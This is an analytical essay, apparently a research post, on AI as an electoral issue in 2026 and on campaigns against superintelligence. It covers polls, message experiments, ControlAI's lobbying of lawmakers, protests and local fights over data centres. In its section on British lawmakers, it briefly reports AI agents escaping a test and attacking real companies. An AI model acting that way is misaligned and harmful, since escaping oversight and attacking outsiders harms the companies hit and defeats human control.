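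Brad Carson, who helps lead Public First, concluded that being in favour of data centres "can't help you". Graham's defeat is consistent with that claim, but AI isn't needed to explain it, since Democrats took Senate seats from Republicans in at least seven states, including Kansas and Iowa. The industry also started spending on the race in the final weeks, when her seat already looked in danger, so its money can hardly have caused her weakness.

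Andrews did campaign on technology. Her proposals included stronger protection for children online and schools without phones. Miller and colleagues do not mention superintelligence among her proposals. Parents can support both ideas without thinking about advanced AI, and the case for a phone ban does not depend on further AI research.

### Candidates who ran against data centres

According to *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026), new Democratic governors in Georgia, Ohio and Texas had promised to halt data centre construction. In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown beat the Republican Jon Husted after opponents attacked Husted for supporting tax breaks for developers. Earlier in the year, the Republican Senate campaign committee had called data centres an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck".

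Texas is more revealing because its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, changed his position. He had said that the state would be the "epicenter of AI development", then announced that it would stop issuing permits for data centres. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some permits. Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said the pause was "in name only" and beat him.

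In the weighted distance model, copying a rival's position removes the issue from the contest only if voters believe the change. In the earlier example, party A was three steps from the voter on AI and party B was one step away, and the voter switched to B when AI's weight reached 0.27. If A adopts B's position and the voter sees a 50% chance that A means it, A's average squared distance from the voter is (9 + 1) ÷ 2 = 5. The voter still switches to B, but only at a weight of 0.43. A doubtful reversal like Abbott's can therefore help a candidate, though less than an early and convincing one.

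Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now leads the Alliance for Secure AI, thought Abbott would have done better had he acted sooner and more firmly. But he said Abbott had lost by so much that it was hard to imagine that doing so would have saved him.

Results across many races offer less support for the strategy. Reason reports that Democrats who led with data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Before the election, operatives from both parties told the New York Post that the message was performing poorly. Reason attributes this pattern to Republicans having turned against data centres too, which left Democrats with little to attack. Another possibility is that candidates in harder races were more willing to try a new issue. A simple comparison of advertisements with results can't show which explanation is right.

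Reason nevertheless considers 2026 a data centre election, partly because people's main worry about data centres is their effect on electricity prices, and the cost of living was voters' leading concern. If so, surveys would count much of the issue's influence as concern about prices. The argument is plausible, but it makes AI's importance in the election depend almost entirely on its present effect on prices.

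After the election, the climate advocacy group Climate Power publicised a Hart Research poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Climate Power has an interest in that finding. If it holds up, voters may be starting to see data centres as a Democratic issue. But Edwards-Levy reports that about half of the people who voted for Democratic House candidates thought neither party was better able to handle AI as a whole.

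### Jon Ossoff's victory speech

On election night, after winning re-election to the Senate from Georgia by a wide margin, Jon Ossoff said that "tech titans build bunkers" while warning that the AI they are creating risks human extinction.

Ossoff was attacking the industry's leaders more than making his own forecast. He attributed the warning to them, and used the bunkers to criticize rich people who expect to escape a danger they impose on everyone else. The line could still appeal to voters who think extinction is nonsense. It also did not commit him to a particular policy, since he could go on to propose a treaty on superintelligence or higher taxes on technology companies.

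Ossoff used the word "extinction" in his victory speech, after Georgians had voted, so his margin can't measure how they responded to it. But politicians seldom use a victory speech to try out a subject they think will embarrass them, and some already see Ossoff as a possible presidential candidate. His choice of word suggests that he saw little risk in it. This is a change from 2024 in what a politician felt able to say, though it doesn't show whether voters reward such talk.

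### Whether AI will be the top issue in 2028

Earlier in 2026, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations predicted that AI policy would be the most important issue of the 2028 presidential election. McGuire knew how unlikely this sounded, since AI did not appear in Gallup's latest list of the issues most important to voters. His argument has three steps:

1. AI is improving so quickly that its disruptive effects will arrive sooner than most people expect.
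2. Those effects will become personal, through lost jobs, cyberattacks, dangerous viruses or government monitoring.
3. AI is already unpopular, so voters will turn their anger on a government that has barely regulated it.

For the first step, he cites two studies which found that the abilities of leading models had doubled about every four months since 2024. At that rate, they would double eight times in the 32 months before the election, which gives his figure of models 250 times as capable. The arithmetic is right, but the political effects could grow more slowly than the models' abilities if employers are slow to adopt them.

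The second and third steps are harder to dismiss. When McGuire wrote, 26% of voters had positive feelings about AI and 46% had negative ones. In little more than a year, data centres had gone from a minor local matter to an issue in races for governor and the Senate. Carson told Miller and colleagues that AI safety would be a litmus test in 2028, and Greg Casar, who chairs the progressives in the House, called the midterms an "early tremor" of a bigger earthquake. Both want this to happen, which is a reason to discount their forecasts somewhat. Leading the Future and Guardrails Alliance are putting money behind similar expectations, and both plan to be active in 2028.

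However, the midterms also show that AI is far from being the top issue. It would have to overtake the economy, which led it by 40 points in Pew's October survey. Among Democratic House voters, 59% called the cost of living crucial, about twice the share who said the same of AI data centres. Voters would also have to see a difference between the parties on AI, but in Pew's July survey 51% of adults agreed with neither party on it. That was the highest share among the 12 policy areas, followed by 33% for the budget deficit.

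That gap could close quickly if one party's nominee took a clear position. It could also close without the parties competing over the issue, if both nominees promised guardrails. The contest over data centres suggests that candidates will copy a popular position once they see it working, even when a president from their own party disagrees.

On present evidence, McGuire's forecast looks too strong, although AI will probably matter more in 2028 than it did in 2026. Only a shock that most voters felt directly, such as a wave of layoffs or a serious attack, would make AI a bigger issue than prices. None of the disruptions he describes requires superintelligence, so he could be right about the election even if the candidates said almost nothing about superintelligence.

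His forecast may also be hard to check. If AI eliminates many office jobs before November 2028, many of those affected will tell pollsters their main concern is unemployment or the economy. Polls could then rank AI near the bottom of voters' concerns even if it decided the election.

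## Whether worries about jobs and data centres extend to superintelligence

In the 2026 midterms, most of the AI debate was about electricity prices, jobs and data centres. Some campaigners who fear human extinction hope to build on those concerns. Others expect a movement built on such concerns to settle for cheaper power and rules on chatbots.

### The coalition view

Alex McCoy, head of the left coalition at the advocacy group Humans First, calls job losses, surveillance, harm to children and data centres "symptoms" of an attempt by a few unaccountable investors and executives to gather enormous power. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he argues that the movement will never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies with groups that have their own power. John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, worries mainly about extinction but thinks campaigners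 "have to take side roads to get to the destination".

Their argument has three steps:

1. People act on harms they have felt or can easily imagine.
2. Once people are paying attention, those harms lead on to the larger danger. Someone who fears losing a job to a machine is partway to fearing that machines will make every important decision.
3. Politicians who face a broad coalition will pass rules that also cover superintelligence.

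Leicht rejects the third step because he expects concerns about extinction to be dropped during political bargaining. McCoy replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the groups that organise will shape the legislation.

Concern about present harms could carry over to superintelligence in several ways, and a campaign could achieve one without the others:

- **Agreement:** a voter worried about jobs also agrees that AI could escape human control.
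- **Ranking:** the voter moves superintelligence up the list of issues that matter to their vote.
- **Rules:** the voter supports laws that would constrain superintelligence, for whatever reason.

### Which messages people prefer

The first step has the most direct evidence. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last.

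This method produces a ranking, so some theme has to come last even if every message works. A respondent willing to sign a petition about any of the 18 still had to reject one in every set. With only three messages per theme, one badly worded message can also lower a theme's score a lot. A line about an AI therapist lowered the mental health score, and without it people would have picked that theme as best about as often as worst. According to the summary, existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six.

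The researchers wanted to find messages that would make people take action, but measured only which messages people picked. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own jobs with politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people have no personal experience to connect with an AI takeover. This fits the results better than their other suggestion, that people avoid reminders of death. Such avoidance can't be the whole explanation, because messages about weapons of mass destruction did better, and the theme of children reminded focus groups of teenagers' suicides.

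Two of the four named authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, and a third works for the communications agency Blue State. They take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to fail. But the paper also argues for the kind of campaign such organisations run.

A British trial had a similar result to the American test for extinction but not for jobs. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* had sought funding for message experiments in the United States and Britain. The group's trial of 3,467 British adults, published in March 2026, measured their willingness to act after reading about different harms. Environmental harms scored 100 on its index, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. Jobs may have done worse than in the American test because people can find a message compelling without being willing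 to act on it, though the two countries may also differ.

Both studies help campaigners decide where to start. Neither shows whether hearing about jobs or the environment changes what people think about superintelligence.

### Agreement

People who worry about one danger from AI tend to worry about others. In early 2025 Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults and asked half of them to rate their agreement with statements about AI from −3 to +3. The average was 1.4 for a statement about problems such as bias and privacy, 1.2 for one about severe dangers, and −0.3 for one in favour of speeding AI up. People who agreed with any of the statements about risk tended to agree with the others. They also tended to reject speeding AI up, so the pattern probably isn't due to some people agreeing with everything.

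The correlation doesn't show that one worry leads to another, because a general distrust of technology could produce both. If it does, a campaign that made people angrier about their power bills might not change their views on superintelligence. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi don't settle this, because they tested whether warnings of catastrophe affect concern about present harms, not the reverse.

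In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 people in late September, eight in ten adults wanted the government to keep AI under human control. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that about the same share wanted the government to protect workers, so at least six in ten wanted both (80 + 80 − 100 = 60).

Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, has both worries. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), he says his main concern is losing work to self-driving trucks, then brings up the film "Terminator". He adds that he can't do anything to control AI. A campaign would have to convince him that acting on either worry is worthwhile, but it wouldn't have to lead him from one to the other. Sherman similarly describes the task as persuading people "that they can make a difference".

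People can also mean different things by "control". In June 2025 Seismic surveyed about 10,000 people across the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. It identified one group of educated, politically active people who use AI heavily and fear for their jobs. In focus groups they described AI as part of a wider loss of control, and some blamed the rich and "tech bros". Someone who wants to take power back from executives can agree that humans should control AI without having thought about superintelligence.

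The same ambiguity affects reports from canvassers. In *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk*, a volunteer for Alex Bores describes telling New York voters that people "could lose control over" AI. About 90% stayed for the full conversation, a rate the volunteer had never seen in some 160 hours of canvassing. But the volunteer avoided asking anyone to rank extinction above unemployment, and nobody independently checked the volunteer's judgement of how persuasive the conversations were. One commenter thinks most people would take "loss of control" to mean that employers and governments control AI and ordinary people don't. Another says ordinary people ask both whether AI will take their jobs and whether it will take over the world.

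*101 Humans of New York on the Risks of AI* describes a door-to-door survey in New York and New Jersey that also found concern about AI risk was common, though it warns that people who answer the door to a stranger may not be typical. These accounts are good evidence that some voters will discuss the subject, but weak evidence of how many would be persuaded.

The research firm Engagious came closest to testing the coalition's whole sequence when it ran focus groups of liberals and conservatives in July and August 2026. Participants used dials to show their reactions as they listened to a script that began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, went on to catastrophic risks, and ended with proposals for regulation. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first version of the script supported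 its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

For the second round, Engagious replaced those warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, and participants found catastrophe much more plausible. Most had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

Starting with present harms was therefore not enough to convince the conservatives. The real incident seems to have been much of what persuaded them, and it might have worked just as well without the opening about jobs, but Engagious didn't test that. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, and its summary gives no figures.

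### Ranking

There is much less evidence that present worries make people rank superintelligence higher. The Argument's poll found that even voters who thought extinction likely seldom put AI among their top two issues. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that voters leaned toward economic disruption when asked whether that or AI falling out of human control worried them more. In Seismic's survey, people ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. Transformer reports that every demographic group in the survey put existential risk last among its concerns about AI.

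A successful campaign about jobs could even reduce the weight voters give to superintelligence, because the weights in the weighted distance model sum to 1. Suppose a voter gives 0.10 to AI's present effects and 0.02 to superintelligence, and a campaign doubles the weight on present effects to 0.20. If the extra weight comes from all other issues in proportion, the weight on superintelligence falls to about 0.018. The campaign raises that weight only if concern about jobs spreads to superintelligence enough to offset the loss.

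Some people may come to worry about superintelligence without first worrying about their own jobs. Seismic statistically sorted its respondents into 20 groups, one of which it called "World Guardians". They are older and richer than average, vote often and sign petitions. They feel less at risk of losing their own jobs but are almost twice as likely as others to worry that AI will make life harder for future generations. Seismic estimates that there are 31 million of them in the five countries. They could be the start of an issue public for superintelligence, though their concerns also include climate change and deepfakes, and Seismic didn't show that they would vote on any of these.

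### Rules

Worries about jobs and data centres are most likely to extend to superintelligence as support for rules, because a voter can back a rule without ranking the issue highly. In June 2026, 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Respondents also chose mandatory safety standards over every alternative offered. The institute has an interest in this result, since it describes its work in *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) as educating policymakers and the public about the need for AI oversight to reduce catastrophic risks from superintelligence.

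Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults, provides more direct evidence. Just under two-thirds wanted a pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. The survey was published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence. Support might be lower if people had to accept slower medical research or a weaker economy in return.

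In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and war. Proposals that put safety first were 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than those that put innovation first, and the preference was similar in all three areas. It was stronger among people who expected AI to affect them personally. This is encouraging for the coalition because people seem to apply the same general preference to very different uses of AI. But the experiment didn't cover superintelligence, and Americans showed no clear preference between national rules and the international ones that a pause would probably need.

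In the Engagious groups, people supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government tests of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Campaigners may therefore be able to win support for some of the rules they want without changing anyone's mind about superintelligence.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that anger about suicides linked to chatbots could lead to safety tests, independent audits and legal liability, which would also help against larger dangers. Their model is environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into one agenda. They concede that lawmakers might stop at age limits for chatbots.

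The rules that present harms might prompt would constrain superintelligence to very different degrees:

| Rule | Likely effect on superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Companies supply their own electricity | Little, if they can afford to build power plants |
| Age limits on chatbots | Almost none |
| Safety tests before release | Some, but companies could still use untested models internally |
| Audits and whistleblower protection | Could expose dangerous work, but wouldn't stop it |
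| Guaranteed off switch | Large, if engineers can build one that works on a system more capable than they are |
| Pause until proven safe | Large, if it covers training and other countries join |

Worries about jobs could also turn people against the strictest rules. A commenter on the canvassing post warns that stopping AI completely would now cause a recession, which would split people who fear unemployment from people who fear extinction. If that is right, the two groups might both support safety tests but disagree about a pause.

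### An experiment that would settle more

Researchers could test whether concern spreads by sending voters messages for two months and choosing the topics at random:

| | Second month: unrelated to AI | Second month: loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| **First month: unrelated to AI** | Group A | Group B |
| **First month: jobs and power bills** | Group C | Group D |

If group C ended up more concerned about superintelligence than group A, worry about present harms would have spread to superintelligence on its own. If group D ended up more concerned than group B, starting with jobs would have made the later message more effective. The messages about loss of control should describe a real incident, since that seemed to matter a lot in the focus groups.

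A month after the last message, the researchers would ask people whether they agreed that AI could escape human control and which two issues mattered most to them, listing superintelligence separately from jobs and data centres. They would also ask people to choose between hypothetical candidates who differed on a pause, prices and party. They would need about 2,500 people in each group, or 10,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6% to 8% in the share ranking superintelligence in their top two.

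They could then tell half of each group that AI companies had agreed to pay for their own power and compensate workers who lost their jobs. If support for a pause fell sharply among those people, AI companies could easily break up the coalition by making such concessions.

To test Leicht's prediction, researchers would have to follow real AI bills and record which provisions on superintelligence remained at the final vote, because a survey can't show what Congress would do.

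## What grassroots campaigns have achieved

Campaigners against superintelligence have had more success recruiting lawmakers than drawing people to protests. By the summer of 2026, more than 125 British lawmakers had signed a statement that links superintelligence to human extinction, while the largest American protest on the subject drew at most 200 people. Local groups opposed to data centres have stopped projects and won ballots, mainly out of concern about electricity bills and noise.

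### Four ways to affect an election

A campaign can inform voters directly or work through politicians, new activists or the press. Campaigners usually report whatever is easiest to count, which is rarely what matters for an election.

| What the campaign does | What would count as success | What is easier to count |
|---|---|---|
| Informs people | Months later, they give the issue more weight than similar people who never heard the message | Views and attendance |
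| Shows politicians that voters care | Politicians change a position because they expect it to affect votes | Signatures and emails |
| Recruits activists | New members are still organising at the next election, in places with close races | Crowd size |
| Changes press coverage | Journalists ask candidates about the issue even when nobody is protesting | Headlines about the protest |

### An evening at Harvard

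On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a public talk at Harvard arguing that superintelligence threatens everyone's life. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's answers to the same survey questions before and after the event. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys.

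The average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because people chose from seven ranges, so a few people crossing a boundary could move the median by a whole range. Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

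The people surveyed had chosen to attend a talk by Soares based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if people who were unconvinced were more likely to skip the second, the average shift would look larger than it was. The study also had no comparison group, and Soares helped write it.

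The result suggests that an hour of argument can sway interested newcomers, at least immediately afterward. Kestin and Soares did not ask about voting or survey people again later, so the study can't show success by the standard in the table.

### ControlAI and British lawmakers

ControlAI is a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. Its advisers ask legislators for meetings, explain the danger and invite them to sign a public statement. Signatories agree that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and call for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, but they do not commit to a ban.

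Parliamentary staff and MPs who saw ControlAI's draft statement predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but the first 60 or so meetings produced about 20 signatures. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that one in three of the lawmakers ControlAI had met by mid-May 2025 signed. Most of the lawmakers knew AI only from occasional use of chatbots, and their small staffs had no time to study it.

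The number of lawmakers who had signed passed 100 in early December 2025 and reached 125 by May 5, 2026. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez says the message spread "faster and faster" after the first 40 or 50 signatures because supporters introduced their colleagues. That fits 2025, when the total rose by about 11 a month, from roughly 25 in mid-May to 100 in December. Growth then slowed to about five a month. Fortune (2026) reported a total of more than 125 at the end of July, and ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* gave the same figure in August. The lawmakers who were easiest to persuade may already have signed, or the campaign's staff may have moved on to other work, such as promoting a ban.

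In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, the forum writer lgonza compares ControlAI's campaign with eight other British campaigns and finds it among the fastest. (lgonza belongs to a group that works with ControlAI, and ControlAI commented on the draft.) ControlAI gained about 94 signatures a year, twice the rate of Zero Hour, a campaign for a climate and nature law. But only about 46 of its signatories were MPs, or 35 a year, while the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about 12 months. The People's Pledge had a popular cause, well-connected leaders and Boris Johnson's early support. ControlAI's results are still impressive, since it had about three parliamentary advisers, who started with no contacts.

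The lawmakers' signatures are weak evidence that they fear losing votes over superintelligence. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians, which lgonza credits with five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. But meetings persuaded about half of the lawmakers who attended and hadn't already signed. About as many signatories sit in the House of Lords as in the Commons, so more than a third of the total never face an election.

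### From signatures to bills

The signatories have since held two debates in the House of Lords, and in March 2026, 11 MPs sponsored an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. In Canada, where ControlAI has one staff member, more than 30 lawmakers support its campaign. *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) credits the group's work with a series of parliamentary hearings there.

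On September 8, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in Britain and commit the government to seeking a worldwide ban. A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to back it, but according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), the government considers a ban the wrong approach. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted that this one would get little further than its second reading, scheduled for November 13.

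ControlAI has mostly reached legislators outside the government. In official records, lgonza counted at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Ministers decide which bills get parliamentary time, though meeting them doesn't prove influence.

Events also helped the campaign. Over the summer, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped from a test and attacked real companies, and Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic may have brought signatures to the letter a week later, but it can't have prompted Sobel's bill, which came on the same day as the resignation. In November, Burnham called it "unbelievable" how quickly AI's salience had grown since July (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).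 He based his warning on a letter from the government's own AI Security Institute and on recent cyberattacks.

ControlAI may have helped by preparing lawmakers. When the incidents came, some members of Parliament already understood the argument, including one willing to sponsor a bill. Researchers could test this by comparing lawmakers whom ControlAI briefed before the summer with those who had agreed to a meeting but were still waiting for it. Both groups were interested enough to accept, so if a larger share of the briefed lawmakers spoke out in September, that would suggest the briefings had an effect.

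The United States followed within weeks, as Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, had anticipated. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to ban superintelligence on September 23 and 24. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would also:

- halt work on any AI system trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations until a new federal department had safety rules in place;
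- set prison terms of up to 20 years for people who recklessly break certain provisions.

Both bills were still in committee in November. Sanders had met Soares and his co-author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, in February. That meeting may have mattered more than any demonstration, though Sanders already distrusted the companies.

### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a 30-word statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely. Signatories ranged from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. They also included Prince Harry and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*.

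The organisers counted more than 120,000 signatories in just over a month (Future of Life Institute, *FLI Newsletter November 2025*, 2025). Signing takes seconds, and a senator can't tell from the total how many signatories live in the senator's state or how many would change their vote.

The range of famous names is probably more useful than their number. García Martínez found that lawmakers took the danger more seriously when they could see a list of scientists and company heads who had signed an earlier, similar warning. A politician can also cite Bannon and Rice together as evidence that the cause doesn't belong to one party. Miotti does this for ControlAI in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, while offering a draft bill to congressional offices in both parties.

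### Protests outside the companies

PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI. It organises demonstrations and contacts politicians, and PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament* announces one of its attempts to reach British lawmakers. Its protests are often very small. Holly Elmore, who leads the American branch, has said that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting", according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*

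Some activists have gone on hunger strike. In 2025 Michaël Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices because he thought a company could easily ignore a one-day protest. Guido Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic for 30 days.

On March 21, 2026, Trazzi's group, Stop the AI Race, marched to the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reported dozens of protesters, while the group's event page lists 189 people as having gone. According to Futurism, Trazzi called it the biggest AI safety protest in US history, though turnout was small.

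The marchers wanted each chief executive to promise a pause if every other leading company did the same. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said in January that he was open to this, a few months after protesters put the demand to his company. By September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were calling for slower development too. The protesters might have helped make the idea respectable, but the summer's incidents and the executives' own fears explain these statements at least as well. An executive also risks little by making the promise, since it binds nobody until everybody agrees.

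In *Quick takes*, Trazzi then announced another march, this time to ask San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause in the city. Unlike the executives, these officials answer to local voters. But it is doubtful that a city has the legal power to halt AI research, and a company could move the work elsewhere.

### Local opposition to data centres

Opponents of data centres have achieved much more than the protesters outside Anthropic, partly because they target local decisions. A crowd of about 200 is small outside Anthropic but would overwhelm most county planning meetings, where a few officials decide on a known date and may know some of the objectors personally.

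Data Center Watch, which tracks disputes over data centres, counted 142 activist groups in 24 states between May 2024 and March 2025. In that period local opposition blocked projects worth $18 billion and delayed others worth $46 billion, though some of those projects may have had other problems too. By November 2026 the issue was on local ballots. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that there were about 45 measures and that about 33 restrictive ones passed. Mills had earlier counted 40 wins for opponents out of 41. The two counts may differ because opponents can also win by defeating a measure that would allow a data centre.

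The local groups also showed politicians that voters care. Greg Abbott's late change of position in Texas is the clearest case. Lau, Frame and colleagues note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that many candidates in the year's state races promised action on data centres, and they expect states to move faster than Congress.

Delays affect the development of superintelligence indirectly, by making computing power scarcer and more expensive, but a developer turned away by one county can apply to the next. Landes warns against reading the local votes as support for a ban on superintelligence, because residents were deciding about utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

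### What rallies have done to votes

Comparing places with and without protests can't show what effect protests have, because people protest where a cause is already popular. Researchers can get around this by comparing places where it rained on the day of a protest with places where it stayed dry, since rain keeps people at home whatever their politics.

*Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), by Andreas Madestam and colleagues, examines the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending that held rallies across the United States on April 15, 2009. It compares counties where it rained that day with counties that stayed dry but had the same usual chance of rain at that time of year. In the dry counties, more people attended, the local movement was stronger afterwards, and Republicans won more votes in the 2010 midterms. Members of Congress from places with bigger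 rallies also voted more conservatively.

The researchers estimated that each extra protester brought Republicans between 7 and 14 extra votes. This assumes that rain affected the election only through attendance. Sunshine might also have led to livelier speeches and better television, in which case some of the votes attributed to larger crowds were due to those instead. Neighbouring counties also share the same weather, so the study has fewer independent comparisons than counties.

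If the same ratio held for the 189 people in San Francisco, they would have produced about 1,300 to 2,600 votes. That would not change the result in a city that always elects Democrats to Congress.

*The Power of Youth* (2022), by Marc Fabel and colleagues, examines the German protests of Fridays for Future, the climate strikes that schoolchildren led in 2019. It uses mobile phone data and records of nearly 4,000 protests to estimate how many people took part from each area. The Greens gained more votes in areas with higher participation, even though most of the strikers were too young to vote. The evidence suggested three causes: children influenced their parents, local newspapers covered the environment more, and Green politicians posted more about the climate.

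Johannes Brehm and Henri Gruhl (2024) measured the effect of climate protests on concern about climate change rather than on votes. They used a survey of 24,535 people who happened to be interviewed shortly before or after a protest. Concern was 1.2 percentage points higher afterwards on average, and the rise was largest when concern had been low beforehand. A rise that small, measured within days, might disappear before an election unless the protests continue, as the school strikes did.

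Studies that compare areas also miss any effect a movement has on the whole country. A voter in a village with no protest could still see the strikers on television. The Greens' national share rose from 8.9% in 2017 to 14.8% in 2021, but the comparison between areas can't show how much of the rise the movement caused.

### When nobody has felt the harm

The Tea Party began during a recession, after bank bailouts that many Americans resented. The German climate strikes followed a severe drought in 2018. In both countries, people moved by a protest also had a party to vote for. Someone who leaves a rally against superintelligence usually hasn't felt any harm from it and has no obvious candidate to support.

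Lawmakers also have trouble knowing how to act. One interrupted García Martínez to ask what to do about the problem, adding, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." ControlAI's advisers now suggest specific steps early in the meeting. Voters need something equally specific, such as a bill that their candidate supports or opposes.

Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI in Britain, finds hope in the campaign against the slave trade, which persuaded a public that did not suffer the harm itself. Unlike the harms feared from superintelligence, slavery was already happening, and former slaves could describe it. Abolition also took decades, whereas some people expect superintelligence within a few years. The organised campaign began in 1787, Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and slavery itself lasted about three decades more.

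The German finding about low initial concern and the newcomers at Harvard are both mildly encouraging for a new cause. Campaigners can also use real incidents, as they did in September, to make a future danger easier to picture. But they can't choose when incidents happen, and the public may treat an escaped AI agent as a security failure and lose interest once the company fixes the problem.

### Small crowds and mixed messages

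A poorly attended protest can do harm by leading politicians to think that few people care. The San Francisco marchers were mostly men and nearly all white, according to Transformer, although women tend to worry about AI more than men. Some signs would have puzzled a passer-by, such as one expressing the hope that the companies' chips would "CHIP AND SHATTER".

Growth would bring a different problem, because organisers can't control what a large movement demands. Leicht expects such a movement to drop extinction from its demands altogether. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, fears that people who understand the technology poorly would take over, and gives arguments about data centres' water use as an example. PauseAI's American branch accepts members with any worry about AI as long as they support a pause. This keeps the organisation's own demand fixed, but it doesn't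 control how the press presents that demand. One AI-generated picture used in coverage of the March protest misrepresented both its size and its message by showing a dense crowd and a banner reading "SAVE OUR JOBS".

More confrontational groups can help or hurt their movement. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab cites Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads in 2021. The public disliked the tactic, but her organisation credits the protests with making home insulation a prominent issue and so helping moderate groups win policy changes. She adds that violence can discredit a whole movement.

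### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in, and reportedly found a document listing other AI executives' home addresses. He had written online about the risk of extinction from AI. Within two days, police also arrested two other people over shots fired at the house. They reportedly had no connection with the 20-year-old.

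The 20-year-old had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over the previous couple of years. PauseAI responded that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". It also forbids its members to break the law, which rules out even peaceful civil disobedience.

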